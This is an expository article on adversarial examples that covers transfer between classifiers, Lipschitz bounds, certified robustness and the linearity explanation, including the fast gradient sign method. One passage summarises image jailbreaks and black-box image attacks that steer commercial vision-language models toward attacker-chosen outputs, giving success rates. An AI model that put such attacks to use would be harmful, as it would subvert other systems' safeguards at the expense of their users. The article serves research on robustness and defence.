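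Mistakes shared by separately trained networks are surprising because neither the random starting weights of one network nor overfitting to particular training images can explain them. The cause must lie in something the networks have in common, such as the task, the kind of data or the method of training. Researchers now call this effect transfer. An attacker who can't inspect a classifier can exploit it by making adversarial examples for a substitute model and hoping they also fool the original, as security researchers had already done in 2013.

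### Six models and each other's examples

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial versions of MNIST training digits for each of their six models, then tested each set on the other five. They used the term cross-model generalization for cases where digits made for one model also fooled another. The table below gives error rates in percent, with a row for each set of digits and a column for each model classifying them. The number after "Softmax" is the weight decay. Net 100 and Net 200 each have two hidden layers, with 100 and 200 units per layer respectively.

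| Digits | Softmax 0.0001 | Softmax 0.01 | Softmax 1 | Net 100 | Net 200 | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for Softmax 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Made for Softmax 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| Made for Softmax 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| Made for Net 100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
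| Made for Net 200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Made for the autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Clean training digits | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

The diagonal entries are 100 because the search continued until the model under attack got every digit wrong. The other entries need a correction because a model that already makes many mistakes on unaltered digits will also make them on altered ones.

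The examples made for Net 100 transferred to Net 200 but did no measurable harm to Softmax 1, a linear model. Net 200 mislabeled 6.6 percent of them, all of which can be attributed to transfer because it made no errors on clean training digits or on digits with noise at a distortion of 0.10. Softmax 1 had a higher error of 21.1 percent, but it also mislabeled 21.2 percent of clean training digits.

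The same correction subtracts a model's error on clean digits or under noise, whichever is higher. After it, the examples in the top row, made for Softmax 0.0001, raised no other model's error by more than 4 percentage points. Those made for Softmax 1 kept nearly all their effect on the networks. Net 100 misclassified 48.1 percent of them and Net 200 misclassified 47 percent, from a baseline error of zero. Random noise can't account for this, because even noise more than twice as large caused few errors on these two networks.

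### The most distorted examples transferred best

The Softmax 1 examples raised error the most, but they were also the most distorted. With a distortion of 0.14, they raised the error of the other five models by an average of 52 points over the same baselines. Examples with a distortion of 0.10 raised it by 33 points, and the four remaining sets, all at 0.086 or less, raised it by 2 to 12 points. The ranking of the rows therefore largely reflects the size of the distortion and doesn't show that a heavily penalized linear model is an especially good source of examples that transfer.

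Some of the shared errors at a change of 0.14 may be unsurprising, because a change that large can turn one digit into another. Any reasonable classifier might then assign lower confidence to the original digit.

How often adversarial examples fool another model depends on the model they were made for as well as the size of the distortion. Examples made for Softmax 0.0001 and for Net 200 had nearly the same distortion, 0.062 and 0.065, but the first set fooled Net 100 only 2 percent of the time and the second 20.3 percent.

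Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Net 200's examples fooled Net 100 about three times as often as the reverse, and the small difference in distortion seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The pattern also appears in much larger networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet models and reports that examples made for VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those made for Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG.

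The comparison of the six models was not fair because Szegedy and colleagues did not scale every set of changes to the same size before testing the altered digits on the other models. They did this only in their other transfer experiment.

### Networks trained on different halves of MNIST

In the cross-model test, all six models had learned from the same digits. They could have shared errors because they had all picked up the same peculiarities of those 60,000 images. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three new networks:

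- Network A, with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units, learned from the first half.
- Network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, also learned from the first half.
- Network C had the same architecture as A but learned from the second half.

Each network had ten outputs, one per digit, which is the last number in the paper's names for the architectures, 100-100-10 and 123-456-10. The adversarial examples were made from test images, which none of the networks had trained on. On the unmodified test set, the networks had error rates of 2, 2.1 and 2.1 percent.

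| Digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, distortion 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Made for B, distortion 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Made for C, distortion 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Made for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Made for B, amplified to 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Made for C, amplified to 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
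| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Networks A and C give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture but have different training images and presumably different starting weights. At minimum distortion, examples made for A fooled C 5.9 percent of the time, and examples made for C fooled A 8.2 percent of the time. Noise of about the same size gave error rates of 2.4 percent on C and 2.2 percent on A, hardly more than on clean digits. Transfer therefore accounts for about 3.5 points from A to C and 6 points from C to A.

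These effects are small, and they may have been measured on only a few hundred digit images. Nearly all the transfer rates in the two tables are multiples of 1/256, to within rounding. For example, 5.9 percent is 15 images out of 256, 6.25 percent is exactly 16, and 8.2 percent is 21. If each rate does come from 256 images, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 5.9 percent figure is about 4 to 9 percent. That is still above the noise rate, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The tables also cover only one network of each kind, and a second training run might have given different numbers.

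Minimum distortion is a hard test of transfer, though, because it tends to push an image barely across the attacked network's decision boundary. If the other network's boundary lies even slightly further in the same direction, that network still classifies the image correctly. A low transfer rate could mean that the two networks have unrelated weaknesses, or that they have nearly the same weakness at slightly different distances from the original image.

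### What happened when the changes were larger

Szegedy and colleagues also scaled each change up to a distortion of 0.1 while keeping its direction. Network C's error on examples made for A rose from 5.9 to 43 percent, and A's error on examples made for C rose from 8.2 to 27 percent. Noise of the same size caused error rates below 3 percent. These results are much better evidence than the unscaled ones that networks trained on different images share some weaknesses. Scaling also removed the difference in size that made the cross-model table hard to interpret.

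The printed formula for the amplified image is

x + 0.1 · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

where x′ is the original adversarial example. Taken literally, it shrinks the change. Dividing by the L2 norm leaves a vector of length 1, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a length of 0.1, which for 784 pixels is a distortion of only 0.0036. To get 0.1, the norm has to be the root-mean-square change per pixel, which makes the L2 length 2.8. The formula also does nothing to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

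The paper reports an average increase of 40 percent, but an increase from 0.06 to 0.1 is about two thirds. The 40 percent probably comes from dividing the difference by the larger number. The correction slightly affects the interpretation, because an L2 length of 2.8 is almost exactly the distance between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9. The noise results suggest that most changes of that length leave a digit readable. However, these examples no longer use the smallest changes that fool a network.

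### Does sharing training data matter?

Amplified examples made for network A fooled network B 98 percent of the time, and those made for B fooled A 96 percent of the time, even though their architectures differ. One network has more than four times as many units in its second hidden layer as the other. Between networks trained on different halves of the training images, the rates were only 22 to 50 percent, so sharing the training images mattered more than sharing the architecture. Szegedy and colleagues also say that the examples become considerably less effective on a network trained on separate data.

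Changing both the training data and the architecture did not reliably reduce transfer more than changing the data alone. At a distortion of 0.1, examples made for C fooled B, which differed in both, 50 percent of the time, and A, which differed only in data, 27 percent of the time. In the opposite direction, C misclassified 22 percent of the examples made for B and 43 percent of those made for A. With only one network in each role, these results show little more than that B was easier to fool with other networks' examples.

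The two halves share no images, but they are similar because both come from MNIST. Unless the researchers split the data by writer, the same person's handwriting can appear in both. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the errors don't depend on particular training images than that they don't depend on MNIST as a whole.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports the closest follow-up. The researchers trained models on five separate MNIST subsets of 10,000 digits and made 10,000 adversarial examples for each model from the test set. At least 49 percent of the examples transferred between convolutional networks, and more than 94 percent transferred between logistic regression models (also called softmax classifiers). These rates are far above 5.9 and 8.2 percent, but the attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3, which allows about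 three times the distortion of the amplified examples. Shared errors evidently also occur in models other than neural networks. In a separate test with models trained on the full set of 50,000 digits, examples made for logistic regression also fooled a support vector machine 91.43 percent of the time and a decision tree 87.42 percent of the time.

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of shared data depended on the dataset. They trained pairs of networks that shared between 0 and 100 percent of their training images, keeping the number of images constant, and also varied how many classes the two networks had in common. Sharing more data correlated with more transfer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on Mini-ImageNet, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. On CIFAR-10 the correlation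 was −0.43, so networks with fewer images in common tended to share more errors. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for the reversal.

### What the 2013 experiments left untested

Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper reports transfer rates only for non-convolutional models on MNIST, and gives none for AlexNet or QuocNet. Its evidence of shared errors therefore comes from different experiments than its almost invisible changes to photographs, although summaries of the paper often combine the two. The paper does not show that any of the slightly altered photographs classified as "ostrich" would have fooled a second ImageNet network.

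Szegedy and colleagues counted any wrong answer from the second network as transfer, even if an altered 3 became an 8 for one network and a 5 for the other. Shalizi's reading-group notes describe the test as checking whether the second network gives the same target label as the first, but the paper reports only error rates. Agreement on the wrong label would be a stronger result, because two networks can both fail on a difficult image for unrelated reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this agreement in 2014.

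### Transfer on ImageNet

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether adversarial photographs made for one network also fool others, a test missing from the earlier work. They used five ImageNet networks (three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Because the networks made no errors on the original photographs, any errors on the altered versions could be attributed to the alterations.

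| Change to the photograph | Average distortion, in steps out of 255 | Average error of the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Small adversarial change | 1.2 to 1.6 | 8% |
| Large adversarial change | 22.5 to 23.8 | 80% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 23% |

The adversarial rows average over the 20 pairs in which one network classified another's examples, and the noise row averages over all five networks. The small changes were about the size of those that had fooled AlexNet (1.7 steps on average), and no network misclassified more than 16 percent of another's examples at that size. With the large changes, error rates were between 61 and 95 percent. The 2013 claim therefore holds on ImageNet, but most examples transferred only when the changes were more than ten times the AlexNet average.

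Attacking several networks at once made it easier to fool a network not used in the attack. When Liu and colleagues optimized each image against four of five networks together, the fifth misclassified 94 to 100 percent of the images, even though the distortion was lower, at about 17 steps.

Chosen labels transferred much less often. When images were optimized to get a particular wrong label from one network, another network gave that label at most 4 percent of the time, even with changes of about 23 steps. Optimizing against four networks together raised the rate to between 11 and 46 percent, at about 30 steps. The 2013 search also targeted a chosen label, so a second network fooled by an "ostrich" image would probably have given it a different wrong label.

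Even when the attack did not target a particular label, the networks often gave the same wrong answer. Among examples made for VGG-16 that fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label 13 to 40 percent of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the 999 incorrect labels, the two would almost never match.

Many of ImageNet's classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog, so a small change to a photograph may be enough to switch a network's answer from one to another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that a large portion of adversarial examples that transferred between models were assigned to a class already among the top five guesses for the clean photograph. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their large changes transferred 61 to 95 percent of the time, but 29 to 85 percent when an error counted only if the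 correct label dropped out of a network's top five.

### Transfer to newer models

Adversarial examples still transfer better to some image classifiers than to others. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made examples for ResNet-50 by changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. A plain iterative attack of ten small gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 99.6 percent of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16 36.5 percent of the time and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, only 7.5 percent. Like the 2013 tables, these rates count ordinary mistakes as successes.

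An attack that more often fools the network used to create it doesn't necessarily transfer better to other networks. A single large gradient step fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2 percent of the images but fooled VGG-16 on 54.6 percent. Newer methods are designed to transfer, and one that Wang and colleagues tested fooled VGG-16 on 84.6 percent of the images and the transformer on 46.3 percent.

Some attacks on models that handle both images and text have failed to transfer at all. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed that image changes made to fool one CIFAR-10 classifier can fool others trained from different random starting points. They wanted to explain why two earlier studies had found no transfer of image jailbreaks, which are images optimized to make a model comply with harmful requests. They argue that a picture enters many image-text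 models as a change to internal representations, which differ between models even when the models behave alike.

Other attacks now make commercial systems describe what the attacker chose instead of what the image shows, which the 2013 experiments did not test. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, optimized images for this purpose on three open models. The average success rate across ten leading commercial models was 36.2, 44.0 or 77.1 percent, depending on the method. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used another method that did not require access to the target models' gradients. Its success rate was 60 percent on GPT-6 Astra, 61 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97 percent on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

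## Bounding how far a network amplifies a small change

A faint change to an image can alter the label only if the network turns it into a large enough change in the class scores. Szegedy and colleagues therefore calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change. This is the only theoretical analysis in their 2013 paper.

It rests on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If a function φ has the constant L, then for every input x and every change r,

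‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

All lengths here are L2 norms. Computing the exact constant is feasible only for very small networks, so Szegedy and colleagues looked for an upper bound layer by layer.

### From single layers to the whole network

Suppose the first layer has the constant L₁ and the second has L₂. A change r to the image alters the first layer's output by at most L₁‖r‖. The second layer can magnify that difference by at most L₂, which gives L₂L₁‖r‖. Continuing through all K layers gives

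L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

Most of AlexNet's layers turn an input x into max(0, Wx + b), where W is the layer's matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. For example, 5 and −2 differ by 7, but after the replacement they are 5 and 0 and differ by 5. The constants b cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so

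‖max(0, W(x + r) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖r‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, which equals its largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix that triples horizontal lengths and halves vertical ones has singular values of 3 and 0.5, so a layer with these weights has a constant of at most 3.

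For a fully connected layer, standard software finds the largest singular value directly. A convolutional layer is also a matrix multiplication, but its matrix is very large. AlexNet's third convolutional layer turns 43,264 numbers into 64,896, so its matrix has 2.8 billion entries, most of them zero.

The Fourier transform makes it unnecessary to build this matrix. It rewrites each channel of an image as a sum of waves, without changing the Euclidean length of the vector. Because a convolution applies the same filter at every position, it can strengthen, weaken or shift a wave but can't change its frequency. At each frequency, the layer therefore reduces to a small matrix that mixes channels, with 256 inputs and 384 outputs in the third layer. The layer's norm is the largest singular value of any of these small matrices.

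The calculation needs an extra step for AlexNet's first layer because that layer moves its filters four pixels at a time. At that spacing, waves of different frequencies can look identical, so the calculation has to treat 16 frequencies together.

Szegedy and colleagues also argue that max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, adds nothing to the bound. That is correct if the windows don't overlap, since each input can then affect only one output. But AlexNet's windows are three positions wide and only two apart, so a single value can be the largest in four windows. A change to that value then appears four times in the output, which doubles the change's L2 length. Avant and Morgansen prove in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) that the Lipschitz constant of max-pooling is the square root of the largest number of windows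 that share an input. AlexNet has three of these pooling layers, so the corrected product is eight times larger.

### What the bounds guarantee for AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues list a bound for each layer with weights. They also derive a formula for normalization layers, which rescale values according to the activity around them, but leave AlexNet's out of the list. The last column below gives the product of the listed bounds.

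| Layer | Upper bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Without the pooling correction, a change to the image could be at most about 790,000 times longer when it reaches the class scores.

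An upper bound on L also gives a guarantee, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, state explicitly. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by a margin g. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the top score by g/2 and raise the other by g/2, which is a change of length g/√2 in the scores. A perturbation r can change the scores by at most L‖r‖, so the label can't flip as long as

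‖r‖ < g / (√2 L)

With g = 10 and L = 790,000, this radius is about 0.00001. The average change that fooled AlexNet probably had an L2 length of about 2.5, more than 250,000 times the radius. Even raising one colour value of one pixel by a single step out of 255 changes the input by 0.004, about 400 times more than the guarantee covers. These figures assume that the network takes pixel values from 0 to 1. If the layer bounds apply to raw values from 0 to 255, the radius is 255 times smaller.

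The guarantee is valid, apart from the omitted layers and the pooling error, but it gives almost no information about AlexNet. A network can also fail with far less amplification than this. For a change of length 2.5 to erase a margin of 10, the network has to amplify it only about threefold.

Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small upper bound can rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist. They also say that their analysis isn't meant to explain transfer. The analysis is consistent with both causes that researchers soon proposed for adversarial examples, rare pockets of error and nearly linear behaviour.

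### Why the bound is so loose

In reading-group slides from 2014, Shalizi called the Lipschitz explanation "not very persuasive". He objected that Szegedy and colleagues could only bound the Lipschitz constant from above. He also objected that the constant is a global property, determined by the steepest place anywhere in the input space, while adversarial examples concern what happens close to particular images.

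Later measurements strongly support the first complaint. Zou, Balan and Singh repeated the Fourier calculation in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), using another trained copy of AlexNet without its fully connected layers. The five convolutional bounds multiplied to about 2,510. They then measured the steepest slope at each of 500 ImageNet photographs, and the largest was 1.44. The product was about 1,700 times the largest amplification they measured.

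Part of the reason is that the direction one layer stretches most may be one the previous layer hardly produces. Suppose one layer triples horizontal lengths and halves vertical ones, and the next halves horizontal lengths and triples vertical ones. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together they stretch everything by 1.5. Zou and colleagues add that max-pooling and replacing negative numbers with zero both tend to bring points closer together, an effect the layer bounds don't include.

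Amplification was lower still between unrelated photographs. Across a million random pairs, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 0.007. The steepest slopes apparently hold only over short distances and point in different directions for different images. An attacker can still use them. Zou and colleagues moved 50 photographs along the direction of greatest local amplification until AlexNet changed its answer, which took a change of about 1 percent of the image's length. So measuring amplification can be useful if it is measured at the individual image.

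Shalizi's second complaint seems to matter less than the first. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each source of looseness contributed to the bound for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The calculated bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, but that slope was only 1.13 times the steepest one they found near the images. The remaining gap, between the local estimate and the smallest adversarial change they found, was a factor of 1.82. A search can miss the steepest slope, so these figures are estimates, but they suggest that most of the looseness came from multiplying the layers' worst cases.

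Calculating a bound only for the neighbourhood of one image improves the guarantee, but not enough. Avant and Morgansen did this by leaving out units that must stay at zero for every small change to the image. For one MNIST digit, the radius within which no change can fool the network rose from a guaranteed 0.0005 to 0.052. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, it rose from 0.0004 to 0.004, but the smallest change they found that fooled the network was still about 600 times larger than the new radius.

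### Training networks to have small bounds

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training, which they thought might also reduce ordinary error, but they didn't test this. Scattering networks, which use fixed wavelet filters instead of learned ones, were already known to have a constant of 1, so a network could have a small constant. It remained unclear whether a network could learn its filters under such a limit and still classify well.

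In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) turned the suggestion into a working method. After each training update, they adjust every weight matrix to bring all its singular values closer to 1. A matrix whose singular values all equal 1 stretches no direction more than another. This also removes the mismatch between layers that makes the product such a loose bound. Their networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10 and resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary networks did. But the adjustment only brings the singular values close to 1, so it doesn't guarantee a strict bound.

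A small constant does not by itself make a network robust, because scaling down the last layer's weights and biases shrinks g as much as L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Lipschitz Thinking* with two networks and one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which disappears after a change of about 0.07 to the image. A network with a constant of 1 is guaranteed to classify the same image the same way after any change smaller than 0.24.

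Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore trained networks to guarantee a chosen radius, c. During training, they added √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, so the correct class had to win by a margin large enough to certify that radius. Training could achieve this by increasing the margin or lowering L.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the best answer to the objection that a global constant is too crude. It proves that if local constants can certify some finite set of images for one classifier, another classifier exists whose global constant certifies all of them at the same radius. The second classifier's score grows at a constant rate with distance from the decision boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, but the networks they trained had much tighter global bounds than standard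 ones. On MNIST, 63 percent of test digits were both correctly classified and certified safe from any change shorter than 1.58. In the units of the 2013 paper, that is a distortion of 0.056, almost as large as the average change that had fooled the network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

Guarantees like this also depend on the software that computes them. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable errors in the reference program for Leino and colleagues' method. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42 percent of MNIST test digits at the same radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common way to estimate a singular value approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation too early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. The demonstration was designed to exploit such weaknesses and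 doesn't show that the 63 percent figure is wrong.

Researchers have since moved from penalties to networks that satisfy the limit exactly, either because of how they construct the weight matrices or because the training algorithm never leaves the set of allowed matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the second approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Their results for the largest one on ImageNet, with separate training for each radius, were:

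| Certified L2 radius | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, the best earlier network of this kind in their comparison had certified 14.2 percent. The new radius is about 100,000 times what the 2013 bounds guarantee for AlexNet with a margin of 10, and the guarantee covers every possible attack of that size. But the radius is less than half the length of the average change that fooled AlexNet. The guarantee also greatly reduces accuracy. Even the network trained for the smaller radius is slightly less accurate than a single AlexNet was in 2012 (about 59 percent).

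The method also doesn't carry over easily to transformers. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so amplification can grow without limit as the input grows. A standard attention layer therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

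## Rare pockets or linear behaviour as the cause

In the closing paragraph of their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues suggested why a network that classifies new images well can fail on images that look just like ordinary ones. Adversarial examples, they wrote, might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. Elsewhere in the paper they described low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit. They presented the explanation as a guess and said they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

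In December 2014, Goodfellow and Szegedy, two of the seven who wrote the 2013 paper, published nearly the opposite explanation with Jonathon Shlens. They argued that networks misclassify adversarial examples because the networks behave too much like linear models, and that these errors fill broad regions of the input space rather than rare pockets.

### Dense but improbable

A set of numbers is dense if every point on the number line has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. The rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers, are dense. For instance, the fraction 3.14159 is within 0.00001 of π, and adding more digits of π gets closer still. Yet a number picked at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. This is because one can list all the fractions and cover the first with an interval of length δ/2, the second with one of length δ/4, the third with δ/8,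 and so on. The intervals cover every fraction, but their total length is at most δ, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn the comparison into a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. It never makes a mistake on randomly chosen test numbers, although each has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The example shows that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still be vulnerable at every input. It doesn't show why training would produce such a strange rule, and Tanay and Griffin find no mechanism in the 2013 paper beyond the suggestion that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

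### What continuity rules out

A neural network can't implement a rule like this because its scores are continuous, which means a small enough change to the input keeps the change in the scores below any chosen limit. Let g(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that g is positive where the network is right and negative where it is wrong. If g is −2 at some image, it stays below zero throughout a small ball around that image. Every misclassified point that isn't an exact tie therefore lies inside a region of errors with some volume, and random sampling has a nonzero, though possibly tiny, chance of landing there, whereas its chance of landing on a rational number is zero.

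This alone doesn't defeat the pocket hypothesis, because "extremely low probability" need not mean zero. The intervals that cover the fractions are dense, and every point in them has some room around it, but their total length is almost zero. But if g is 2 at a correctly classified image, g stays above zero in a small ball around that image. The ball contains no errors, so the errors can't be dense. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, use this argument in a lemma about idealized networks and note that it refutes the comparison with the rationals.

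Szegedy and colleagues could have noticed this themselves, because they calculated finite Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet's layers, and a finite Lipschitz constant implies continuity. But the argument gives almost no information about the size of the error-free ball, and their bounds guarantee only a tiny one. Continuity therefore rules out the literal comparison but not a looser version, in which small pockets lie a short distance from every image and fill a tiny share of the space.

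Errors can also become dense in the limit, as the training data grows. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) proves this for binary classifiers that fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. The proof assumes that any training example has some chance of a wrong label and that the classifier's overall error still approaches the lowest possible as the data grows. Each mislabelled example then has a small basin of errors around it. For any distance, however short, enough training data will put an error within that distance of every point, while the total probability of the errors falls to zero. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the basins to raisins in bread.

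Any finite training set still leaves gaps between the basins, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Gal and Smith's lemma. The theorem also doesn't explain the errors on MNIST, because the number of examples needed to spread basins throughout a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and 60,000 digits are far too few for 784 dimensions.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with linear models, which can't have pockets. A linear classifier with two classes divides the space with a single flat boundary and gives every point on the same side the same label. Small changes had also fooled the linear softmax classifiers in 2013, so adversarial examples don't require extreme nonlinearity.

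If no value in an image changes by more than the 1/255 step that ordinary image files can store, a classifier has no good reason to respond differently. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore measure a perturbation r by its maximum norm and allow each value to change by at most ε. A linear classifier computes its score as a dot product between the weights w and the image, so

w · (x + r) = w · x + w · r

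To raise the score as much as possible, add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. That is r = ε · sign(w), and each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|:

w · r = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. (The 2014 paper omits ε from its formula for the perturbation but includes it in the result.) In the earlier two-pixel example, where the shortest change was (0.06, 0.08), the smallest change under the maximum norm raises both pixels by 0.5/(3 + 4), or about 0.071.

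The number of inputs appears in the result but not in the limit on each change. Suppose ε is 0.01, about 2.5 steps out of 255, and m is 0.1:

| Inputs | Signs matched to the weights, εmn | Random signs, typical effect εm√n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST digit) | 0.78 | 0.028 | 28 |
| 150,528 (colour photograph) | 150.5 | 0.39 | 388 |

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect is ε times the L2 norm of the weights, which equals εm√n if all n weights have magnitude m. A photograph has 192 times as many inputs as a digit image, which makes the matched effect 192 times as large but the random effect only about 14 times as large.

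Part of this growth comes from the choice of norm. Changing each of n values by ε gives an L2 length of ε√n. At a distortion of 0.01, that length is 0.28 for the digit and 3.9 for the photograph. If the L2 length stayed fixed, the largest possible effect on the score would grow only in proportion to √n.

Errors that random noise rarely finds don't have to lie in small pockets. They can fill half the space, on the far side of a flat boundary. In 784 dimensions, noise five times as long as the shortest misclassifying change would cross such a boundary about once in 100 million tries. Szegedy and colleagues' networks had a much higher error rate, about 5 percent, under noise of roughly this size, presumably because some digits lie much closer to a boundary than the average.

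By the same formula, the smallest ε that brings a score s to zero is |s| divided by the L1 norm of the weights, or |s|/(mn). For a score of 5 and an average weight of 0.1, that is 0.064 for the digit and 0.0003 for the photograph, the latter being less than a tenth of a brightness step. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a version that moves each value twice as far, which turns a score of s into −s. These calculations keep the score and the average weight the same as the image grows, but Tanay and Griffin object that the score would normally grow too.

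Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture. The model responds to whatever pattern lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a blog post, gives an example with ten inputs and weights of 1 or −1. Moving each input by 0.5 in the right direction raises the score from −3 to 2 and the probability of the second class from 5 to 88 percent. The post then applies the idea to a softmax classifier trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Adding a small fraction of the goldfish weights to an image is enough to make the classifier label it "goldfish". The classifier was only about 3 percent accurate, so fooling it is unremarkable. Varying the regularization gave a more interesting result. A weakly regularized version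 was 2.8 percent accurate and gave wrong labels with 100 percent confidence to images that looked virtually unchanged. A strongly regularized version was harder to fool but only 1.6 percent accurate, the same trade-off that weight decay had produced on MNIST in 2013.

### A one-step attack as a test

Goodfellow and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks by pointing out that designers deliberately make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero is linear on either side of zero. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, work best when their inputs mostly fall in the nearly straight middle section of the curve.

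If that is right, the approximation loss(x) + g · r, where g is the input gradient, should hold well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of an image. It has the same form as a linear classifier's score, with g in place of the weights. If no value may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises it most is therefore

r = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It uses one gradient calculation, while the L-BFGS search uses many. It is predicted to raise the loss by ε times the L1 norm of g.

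For logistic regression with two classes, the method is exact. The loss depends on the image only through the score w · x + b, so it rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a model that separates 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99 percent. Every 3 received the same pattern of changes and every 7 received its reverse, so the changes depended only on the image's class.

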